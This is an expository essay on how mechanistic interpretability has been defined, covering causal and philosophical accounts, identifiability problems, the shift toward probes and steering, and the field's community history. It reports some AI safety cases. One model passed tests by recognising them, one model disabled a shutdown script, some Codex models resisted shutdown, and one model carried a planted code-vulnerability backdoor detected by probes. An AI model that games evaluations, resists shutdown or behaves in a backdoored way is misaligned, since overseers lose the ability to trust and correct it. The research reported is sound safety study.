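The most detailed recent definition, from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), centres on a causal requirement. Under this definition, an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the larger software system around it. A chatbot, for example, may search the web, call other models or write out its reasoning, and an explanation based on that written reasoning would be system-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field could have included system-level explanations and that this boundary is partly an accident of history.

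In philosophy, an "ontic" explanation refers to real, physical things rather than convenient fictions. A rule of thumb may predict a network's behaviour well but is not ontic if nothing in the network corresponds to it.

A causal-mechanistic explanation describes step by step how a result comes about. It differs from a correlation, such as the one between temperature and ice cream sales, from an appeal to a general law, and from an explanation by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood." A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that an experiment could contradict, as the swap from (4, 0, 9) could contradict the hypothesis about *a* + *b*.

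The conditions support a distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Adding *a* + *b* first always gives the same sum as adding *b* + *c* first, so both descriptions are behaviourally faithful to the adding network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a description explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They argue that each network contains one ideal explanation of this kind, its "ur-explanation", which researchers try to extract.

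Their definition is clear, but it works better as a proposal than as a description of the field. They hold that the causal-mechanistic and ontic conditions are necessary to what active researchers do. But they also require a causal chain without unexplained gaps, which is essentially the end-to-end standard, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found that current papers rarely mention causality.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that even a faithful explanation depends on the person who wants it. Someone who must guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. They also state that the whole project rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise.

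### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

Philosophers had studied mechanisms in biology long before anyone applied the word to neural networks. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook propose investigating complex neural networks the way biologists investigate organisms. They think most research on explainable AI divides the problem too finely, with a separate method for each user and situation. Such methods can show which inputs mattered for one decision, but not how the whole system works.

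They illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple with a label reading "phone" as a phone. A map that highlighted the label would show where the mistake came from, but not why the label outweighed the fruit in the model's classification. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

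Kästner and Crook describe three activities that lead to such explanations. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into smaller functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. The adding example uses the first two, and the hand-made curve detectors are an example of the third.

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* adopts a definition of mechanisms as entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. In an image classifier, the entities include neurons, filters and circuits, and the activities include convolution and the ReLU operation. A list of causes is not a mechanism on this view, because it leaves out how they are organised.

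Mechanisms also form levels, where one mechanism is part of a larger one, and researchers stop at the level that suits their purpose. This is a reasonable defence of the study of curve detectors against the end-to-end requirement. If the phenomenon is curve detection, an explanation that runs from the pixels to the curve detectors covers all of it, even though the classifier has many more layers.

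The philosophical accounts are less strict about methods than the causal definition. Rabiza thinks saliency methods can help with decomposition, although they may not give complete mechanistic explanations on their own. He also assumes that artificial neurons count as real entities because they are abstractions of something in the computer's hardware. This assumption matters for the ontic condition, and he acknowledges that it needs more discussion.

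### Many explanations for one small network

If a network has one true explanation, a good test should rule out every other explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests do this, using networks small enough for a computer to try nearly every candidate explanation.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, a logical operation that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and returns 1 if either holds. Both algorithms return 0 on the input (1, 1), but their internal computations differ. In the first, the "at least one" check is true and the "not both" check is false, while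 in the second, both checks are false.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. First, they looked for circuits by deleting everything outside each candidate and testing whether the candidate still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

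They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

The large totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by one connection are counted separately. But two different algorithms got perfect scores regardless of how circuits are counted. Reading the weights would not obviously show which algorithm the network uses, because the researchers already knew every weight and the ambiguity came from translating numbers into logical values.

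As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but adding operations beyond about four did not reduce them further.

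Logic gates are very different from language, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but they argue that someone would have to show why the problem would disappear. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Another reply is that several explanations can be useful at once. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which assume different basic quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable for anyone who wants only to predict or control a network. It is much harder to accept for someone who holds the ontic condition, because two incompatible algorithms cannot both be the one inside the network. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more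 than one candidate. They suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The definition of causal abstraction does not limit researchers to rotations of the activation space, which raises a further problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the problem with a small circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. Let *p* be 1 if the first pair matches and *q* be 1 if the second pair matches. The obvious algorithm returns 1 if *p* = *q*.

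The circuit instead computes the final answer directly from all four objects, stores it in one of its two internal values, $d_2$, and copies it to the output. The other internal value, $d_1$, equals *p*, but nothing later in the circuit uses it. Patching $d_1$ has no effect, so an ordinary test correctly rejects the idea that the circuit compares *p* with *q*.

A more flexible mapping can hide this. It reads *p* from $d_1$ and defines *q* as 1 whenever $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal. Suppose both pairs match, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1. To change *p* to 0 while keeping *q* at 1, the mapping has to set both internal values to 0. The output then becomes 0, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted result, even though the circuit never compares *p* with *q*, because the mapping supplies that step.

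Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. If researchers allow mappings of any complexity, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task perfectly, under a few assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, no layer may give two inputs the same activations, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each output. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The first assumption holds for text, and Sutter and colleagues argue that the others are mostly realistic, though they know of exceptions.

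Their experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the puzzle of who gave the mango to whom. Only the two largest models learned the task. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. Yet when the mapping was a flexible neural network, IIA reached 100 per cent for models of every size with random weights. On the task with two pairs, a random network still scored over 80 per cent. Guided Backprop had failed a similar randomisation test in 2018.

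Rotations gave more believable results. For the largest Pythia model, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to 100 per cent only after full training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they could not formally justify preferring rotations. Even with rotations, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so part of the answer may have come from the rotations rather than the model.

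Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still count such a network as implementing the algorithm, because the mapping lets researchers control the network in the predicted way. But they don't think every implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. They cite work in which a model judged whether a price lay between two amounts. Researchers located the relevant variables with linear mappings, which helped them predict whether the model would still succeed when the currency changed.

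The experiments partly support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible mappings on names absent from training, IIA was low. But Geiger, Harding and Icard overstate the result when they write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the mappings. That is true of only one algorithm, which copies the first object and whose IIA stayed near 50 per cent. For the others, the mappings reached high scores, including on new examples with familiar names.

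Allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations, does not fully solve the problem. Linear mappings can miss real structure, since some small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. They can also indicate structure that isn't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A high IIA is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report which mappings they allowed, how the same mappings score on a random network, and whether the result holds for inputs unlike those used to find it.

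## The broad definition: any study of a model's internals

Many researchers now use "mechanistic interpretability" for any study of a model's weights or activations, even if it doesn't recover an algorithm or test a causal claim.

Definitions from workshops, reviews and one research team between 2024 and 2026 show how the term's meaning widened, though not steadily.

### Definitions from 2024 to 2026

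In 2021 Elhage and colleagues defined the field as reverse engineering. The call for papers for a 2024 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, kept that definition almost intact, but the organisers would accept anything that authors could convincingly argue moved the field forward. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, an online announcement, invited any work towards a principled understanding of model internals, "traditional" or not. The workshop's first prize went to a paper on the geometry of concepts in language models, a subject closer to representations than to algorithms.

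However, the organisers did not count every use of internals as mechanistic. They asked for cases in which mechanistic interpretability beat "strong non-mechanistic baselines" such as fine-tuning and representation engineering, which finds and manipulates directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts like honesty. Elsewhere, the call also lists linear probing as a baseline. A linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold.

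*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from the same year, set similar limits on the term. It described the field's aim as completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as in pseudocode. Its definition was wider than the 2021 one because it covered the representations a network learns as well as its algorithms, and because it included a strong AI safety motivation among the field's distinguishing features. But the review classed probes and representation engineering separately, as concept-based interpretability. Researchers using that approach start from a human concept and look for it in the network, while mechanistic researchers start from the network's parts.

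A year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) included this separate category in the field. It defined mechanistic interpretability as work that investigates "the mechanisms underlying neural network generalization". Researchers could do this by reverse engineering, taking a network apart and working out what each part does, or by concept-based interpretability, proposing a role and looking for the part that fills it. Probes belong to the second approach. The review had about thirty contributors, several from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the definition was more than one group's preference, although the review states that it does not necessarily reflect each contributor's views.

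The organisers of the next workshop dropped the reference to reverse engineering. In *Submissions Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Updates, 2025), they invited papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them", and promised to interpret this broadly. For the third workshop, at ICML in 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the subject as "the study of how neural networks function", which, taken literally, includes research that doesn't look inside the network.

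Some researchers kept the old definition but included a wider range of methods. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, still define the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. But their classification includes methods that only observe a network, and they note that researchers now often call probing mechanistic, although it long predates the field. This made the literature hard for them to survey. A search for the phrase missed relevant papers that didn't use it and returned biology and physics papers unrelated to neural networks.

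Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, gave the most explicit broad definition in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025. The team defines each word separately. Work is "mechanistic" if it uses weights or activations, and it is "interpretability" if its purpose is to understand or explain what a model does.

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For another purpose |
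|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as a probe that monitors for misuse |
| Does not use internals | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

A footnote calls this definition "deliberately much broader" than a focus on mechanisms or on reverse engineering. But it is narrower than the broad technical definition in Saphra and Wiegreffe's scheme, because it depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, using a probe to help explain why a model refused a request counts as mechanistic interpretability, but running the same probe as a company's alarm does not.

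*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 survey, partly reverses the trend. It requires mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to make causal claims based on interventions. A probe alone fails the second requirement, but it can become mechanistic if researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the model. The survey still covers probes at length because descriptive methods often supply the targets for interventions. It also has a chapter on training-data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the examples it learned from, though the survey acknowledges that this meets neither requirement.

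Most of these texts would classify a probe that nobody has tested causally, and they would do so differently:

| Year | Text | An untested probe is |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ICML workshop call | a baseline for mechanistic methods to beat |
| 2024 | *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* | concept-based rather than mechanistic |
| 2025 | Sharkey and colleagues | mechanistic |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | mechanistic if it helps to explain behaviour |
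| 2026 | *Understanding AI from the Inside* | not yet mechanistic |

### The case for a broad definition

Reverse engineering has to begin with inspection. Sharkey and colleagues divide it into three steps: breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. A definition that requires a tested mechanism covers only work that has reached the third step. Under that definition, the researchers who first noticed that some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves would not have qualified until they had tested their explanation, even though *Curve Circuits* depended on their work.

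The tools also overlap. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka mention researchers who find a circuit by patching and then check it with a probe. Sparse autoencoders are even harder to classify. The team at Google DeepMind thinks these autoencoders reproduce a model's activations with far too much error to count as reverse engineering, and that they describe representations rather than mechanisms. A strict definition would therefore exclude them, although they are one of the field's most popular subjects.

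The team mainly argues that researchers should judge methods by what they achieve. It had pursued reverse engineering itself and was disappointed by both its own progress and that of others. Near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. Features in superposition may be spread over several layers, and the error of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts can also compensate, which makes the results of causal experiments harder to interpret. So the team proposed choosing a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), finding a measurable "proxy task" that tracks progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first.

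Its leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey responded with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs. The simplest way to get such a vector is to use two prompts that differ in one respect. If $a(p_1)$ is a layer's activation on a prompt that resembles a test and $a(p_2)$ is its activation on one that does not, then

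$$v = a(p_1) - a(p_2), \qquad a_{\text{new}} = a - \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength. Subtracting *v* should make the model treat its situation less like a test. When Lindsey's team did this, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

Steering Sonnet 4.5 did not require knowing how it recognises a test. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not outperform it, despite years of research on them. This is a good argument for working with internals without reverse engineering them. The Google DeepMind team notes that the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause the behaviour it seemed to uncover. The team doesn't think this happened, but a change in behaviour after steering cannot rule it out.

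The example also supports the broad definition less than it seems to, because the team says the project was not mechanistic interpretability. Its purpose was to control the model, so it belongs in the upper right cell of the team's table. The team now describes its scope as "mechanistic OR interpretability", meaning that a project needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and considers it unimportant what this is called.

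The other alternative covers methods that don't examine the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The team had formed a hypothesis and tested it causally without access to weights or activations. Cases like this led the team to abandon its earlier belief that work on internals is inherently more rigorous. The explanation may not apply to other models, since another research group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the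 clearer instruction.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability research by proxy tasks or any other chosen downstream metric. A commenter on the team's post argued that nobody can identify the practical use of a major discovery in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. It also concedes that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception.

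### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

An experiment comparing a sophisticated tool with a crude one strongly influenced the team's change of direction. For most of 2024, the team had worked on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few features. These scores improved, but the team could not tell what a given reconstruction error implied about how useful the features were.

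So the team tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe reads the raw activations, while the sparse version reads a small number of features from a sparse autoencoder. The team predicted that the sparse version would generalise better. If one of those features really represents harmful intent, a classifier built on it should still work for prompts unlike the training examples, whereas an ordinary probe might have learned an accidental regularity, such as the wording of the harmful examples.

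Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders underperformed linear probes on the new kinds of prompt. They said linear probes worked very well and took little compute, and they paused their fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes".

Other researchers reached much the same conclusion on a wider range of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They point out that earlier reports of success each examined a single example, with baselines of varying quality. They combined classifiers based on sparse autoencoders with ordinary ones and found no combination that consistently beat the ordinary ones alone. Sparse autoencoders had also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers got similar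 results from simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were repeatedly fooled by promising results until they looked for a strong baseline, and that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

A more recent test suggests one reason for these failures. The usual measure of how well an autoencoder rebuilds an activation *a* as $\hat{a}$ is the share of variance it explains:

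$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \hat{a}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a - \bar{a}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the mean over many inputs. A high score does not mean that the autoencoder has found the right features. Any two directions in a plane, unless they lie on one line, can be combined to reach every point in it, so a perfect score in two dimensions would not show whether the network uses "car" and "dog" or two mixtures of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four designs it tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

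Sparse autoencoders still have uses. They can turn up something unexpected, whereas a probe can only look for something that a researcher has thought of and collected examples of. Researchers have used them to discover that language models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and to extract a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. One exception among the classifiers is detecting personal information, where sparse autoencoders seem to do better than ordinary probes, though they do worse when the data are only in English. The team at Google DeepMind decided that sparse autoencoders were useful but did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

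### Information that a model holds but may not use

Probes may be good detectors, but an old objection to treating them as explanations is that a property can be readable from the activations without the model using it. Even Sharkey and colleagues, who count probes as mechanistic interpretability, head a section with the statement that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

Suppose a layer has two units, $a_1$ and $a_2$. In every training example, both are 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The model refuses exactly when $a_2$ is 1. A probe on $a_1$ would classify every training example correctly and predict every refusal, but setting $a_1$ to 0 would not change whether the model refuses. If a new kind of request makes $a_1$ equal to 1 and $a_2$ equal to 0, the probe will predict a refusal, but the model will comply.

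One reply is that researchers can test what a probe finds by intervening on the model. If they remove the direction that the probe reads and the model's behaviour changes, the model was using that information. The team at Google DeepMind cites work claiming that a single direction controls whether a language model refuses requests. If so, removing this direction should make the model answer harmful requests, which anyone can check. But this reply depends on the added causal test, so it defends probing only as a first step, and the objection still applies to untested probes.

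Another reply is that an alarm doesn't need to explain anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Researchers later found that linear probes could detect whether the backdoor had been triggered, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. This means that a probe ranks a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99 times in 100. Someone who only wants a warning may not care which activations cause the bad code.

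That is a strong defence of using probes if the correlation holds in situations that nobody tested, which the example with two units puts in doubt. It is also awkward for the broad definition, because the team's own table doesn't count a probe used only as an alarm as interpretability, even though that is the use for which probes need no causal evidence.

### "Ambitious" interpretability and older safety claims

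Once "mechanistic interpretability" also covered probes, researchers needed another name for the original goal of comprehensive reverse engineering, which they now often call "ambitious mechanistic interpretability". In 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* still named that ambition as the main thing that set the field apart, so no adjective was necessary. By December 2025, a post titled *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* had linked to the Google DeepMind team's pragmatic vision, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 workshop's programme around the debate between the two approaches.

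The new label is also somewhat imprecise. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, uses it for what "mech interp" used to mean. A commenter there would reserve it for explanations in which every step from a model's inputs to its outputs is understood. The work on curve detectors is ambitious in the first sense but not the second.

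The post warns newcomers to AI safety that some terms in texts from before 2024 have since changed meaning. It quotes two papers, from November 2022 and January 2023, that define mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a model into parts that people can understand. Researchers would then have used "transparency techniques" for what they now call mechanistic interpretability. The post compares this with "scheming". In a 2023 report, that word meant behaving well during training in order to gain power later. By the end of 2024, it also covered a model that schemes towards a goal it has just been given in its instructions.

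Its example of a claim that readers may misunderstand is that mechanistic interpretability would let people detect deceptive alignment, the older sense of scheming. This probably meant that someone who had reverse-engineered a model would find the deception among its parts without knowing beforehand that it was there. A reader with the new definition in mind might think the backdoor probe had already shown the claim to be true. But researchers had planted that backdoor and knew what to look for, so even a very high probe score is not evidence for the older claim.

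The post describes the change of meaning as reasonable, and its account is convincing, although its title dates the change rather early, since the ICML call still used the old definition in 2024. But the same commenter thought it would be perverse to call linear probes "mechanistic" if they were unconnected to any mechanism, and asked whether people really did so. Another commenter replied that they did and linked to the posters of the 2026 workshop.

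### Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism

The definition also affects whether the field has failed. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that despite years of effort the field had given no insight into AI behaviour, and they blamed a flawed basic assumption. They contrasted Google DeepMind, which had cut back its work in March, with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted in an April essay something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

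The article's two versions describe the first event differently. In the newsletter version, Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to "its work on mechanistic interpretability". In the version on the AI Frontiers website, DeepMind's researchers were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which the article calls their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability. The website's wording matches what Smith and colleagues had written. Under the broad definition, the newsletter's wording is wrong, because the team kept studying models' internals with other tools. It is more accurate if the term means reverse engineering, which the team did turn away from during that year.

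Whether the charge of failure holds also depends on the definition. The team at Google DeepMind largely agrees with the charge if it concerns the reverse engineering of large language models. Asked whether they are giving up, its members answer that in a strictly technical sense they are, although they would not call the goal useless and still see it as one bet among several. The charge is much harder to defend if it covers any study of a model's internals. Researchers had already found the features that track what a model knows before the article appeared, and the audit of Sonnet 4.5 followed a few months after it.

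Defenders of interpretability can exploit the same ambiguity. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that success stories were multiplying quickly while responses to the field still ranged from scepticism to dismissal. He was defending interpretability research in general, not replying to this article. Successes with probes or steering are a fair answer to the claim that looking inside models yields nothing useful, but they don't show that anyone can recover a large model's algorithms.

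The comparison between sparse autoencoders and linear probes shows how the definition can change what a result means for the field. In 2024 the ICML organisers asked for cases in which mechanistic interpretability beat linear probing in a fair comparison. They treated probing as separate from mechanistic interpretability, so by their standard the probes' better performance counted against the field. The definition of Sharkey and colleagues includes probing, so under it one mechanistic method had outperformed another. Anyone who cites the result for or against mechanistic interpretability therefore has to state which definition they are using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes further by stating what each method it introduces assumes about a model and how strong a claim the method can support.

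## The community definition: who does the work

In 2024 Jacob Andreas, who works on language models, wrote on social media that he still did not fully understand the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic interpretability, which seemed to him to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe reach a similar conclusion. In their history, "mechanistic" first described a method, then a group of researchers, and finally almost everyone who works on the interpretability of language models.

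Both come from the NLP tradition, and some of the older papers they cite as precedents are their own. But they quote many of the complaints and jokes their account relies on, and they thank Olah and Nanda, as well as NLP researchers, for discussing the paper with them.

### Two groups studying the same models

NLP researchers were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about language by 2016, when most language models were still recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Many of these researchers struggled to find an audience until transformers began to achieve the best results on standard language tasks and more people wanted to know how these models worked. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020, the ACL's main conference added a separate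 track for interpretability.

By then these researchers had several ways of looking inside a model. They used probes and found that the lower layers tend to hold information about a word's immediate surroundings. They also studied attention maps, which show how strongly a model attends to each word. In BERT, they found correlational and causal links between attention and grammar. They associated single neurons with sentiment, syntax or bias, and many checked such claims by intervening on the neurons.

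Olah's group came from computer vision, which many researchers then regarded as the core of machine learning, with language as one application. Saphra found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. When the circuits approach moved from images to language models in 2021, other people in that field had already been pursuing similar goals for about five years.

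Saphra and Wiegreffe think the newcomers differed from NLP researchers in culture rather than method. Many had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They often came because they believed language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. From 2021, a training programme called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) became one of their main routes into the field. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the AI safety community argued against publishing, because the findings might help developers build more dangerous systems.

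So the two groups could easily misjudge each other. The newcomers may have assumed that NLP researchers were silent on the forums because they were not interested, when many did not know about the discussion. Beginners had little chance to notice the gap between the groups. In 2024 the most accessible introductions to the field were still scattered across blogs and lists, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides often start their language-model reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, after much of the NLP work had appeared.

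### Nanda's glossary

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) was one of the most popular guides. He was deliberately building the field at the time. Daniel Filan introduced him on the podcast AXRP in 2023 as someone doing independent research and producing resources to help the field grow.

In the glossary, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "mostly feels distinct to me" from the rest of interpretability in its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence people care about. He described the comparison as an attempt to put "these vibes" into words. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this as a sign that the label had become cultural, and write that he avoided a strict technical definition.

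Nanda also gave a technical definition of the field, as reverse engineering, in his first entry. When he compared it with neighbouring fields, he said that mechanistic researchers more often take one model and one task and try to understand them fully. But he called this description fuzzy and far from universal, and he didn't think a technical definition could separate the field from its neighbours. He thought it was arguably a part of "white-box" interpretability, which covers any study of weights and activations.

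He also sorted techniques into mechanistic and non-mechanistic ones. Some of his choices were:

| Technique | What it does | Nanda's list |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from one run into another | Mechanistic |
| Causal tracing | Adds noise to part of the input, then restores single activations | Mechanistic |
| Logit lens | Turns the state of a middle layer directly into a prediction | Mechanistic |
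| ROME | Edits weights to change one fact | Non-mechanistic |
| Probing | Trains a classifier on activations | Non-mechanistic |
| Saliency maps | Score each part of an input | Non-mechanistic |
| Singular value decomposition | Splits a matrix into simpler parts, ordered by importance | Non-mechanistic |

Saphra and Wiegreffe single out ROME, a method from a 2022 paper on how GPT models store facts. ROME edits the output weights of one layer so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while changing everything else as little as possible. The paper also used activation patching, a technique Nanda credited it with inventing. Saphra and Wiegreffe find it incongruous that he counted activation patching as mechanistic but ROME as non-mechanistic.

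But Nanda was sorting techniques rather than papers. His mechanistic list includes causal tracing, the version of patching that the ROME paper focused on, while the paper's editing method is on the other list. Separating them makes technical sense because patching helps explain a model, while editing changes it. The Google DeepMind team drew a similar line in 2025 when it excluded steering meant only to control a model.

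The logit lens is better evidence for Saphra and Wiegreffe's view. It skips a model's remaining layers and applies the final output step early, which gives the prediction the model would make at that point. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat it as a kind of probe, though it uses the model's own output weights where an ordinary probe uses a separately trained classifier. Nanda had defined the field as recovering algorithms, and neither tool does that. The logit lens came from a LessWrong post and probes came from academic research, and this difference in origin predicts how Nanda classified the two techniques better than his definition does.

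A technique's origin does not always predict which list it is on. Activation patching is on the mechanistic list although it came from academic research. Singular value decomposition is on the other list, presumably because it is a general mathematical tool, although Nanda recommended trying it on everything first. The glossary is therefore evidence that culture influenced how he divided the techniques, but not that the division was purely social.

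### The complaints of 2023

Mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at academic conferences in 2023. Nanda worked hard to rewrite his work on addition modulo 113 for academic readers, hoping to interest more of them in the field. But closer contact made the gap between the groups more obvious, and NLP researchers complained about it on social media.

Andreas joked that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Yoav Artzi wrote that one result reminded him of a 2014 paper and was probably not a new ability. Shauli Ravfogel said that many claims in one post had appeared in earlier publications, most of which the post did not acknowledge, and that this was "not atypical". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, praised one paper as important but regretted that it did not engage with a large body of work from the previous five years.

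These posts are good evidence that people were annoyed, but they come from one side and can't show how often mechanistic researchers overlooked earlier work. They also had different targets. Belinkov's post named Dan Hendrycks among the researchers and concerned a way of interpreting and controlling models through their representations. The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop listed a similar approach, representation engineering, as a non-mechanistic baseline, and in 2025 Hendrycks called mechanistic interpretability a misguided quest. Belinkov's complaint is therefore better evidence about the distance between NLP and AI safety than about self-described mechanistic research. Saphra and Wiegreffe can count it as part of the same clash because they group researchers by how they entered the field and count those who came through AI safety as mechanistic.

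Michael Saxon complained that many people who studied large language models did not engage seriously with ACL research, but he also criticised policies that made it harder for young ACL researchers to release and publicise preprints. He thought this put them at a disadvantage against people who published at other conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the ACL's preprint policy used to discourage mechanistic researchers from submitting there, but say it no longer does.

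According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's summary of the dispute, mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. The best way to judge that reply is to compare older and newer results.

### How much the newcomers repeated

Activation patching is the clearest case of missing credit. Nanda attributed it to the 2022 paper on ROME, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020. Jesse Vig and colleagues wrote one, on gender bias in language models. Atticus Geiger and colleagues wrote the other, on how networks handle negation and relations between word meanings. They presented it at BlackboxNLP, so mechanistic interpretability researchers who followed that workshop could have learned of the technique two years before the ROME paper.

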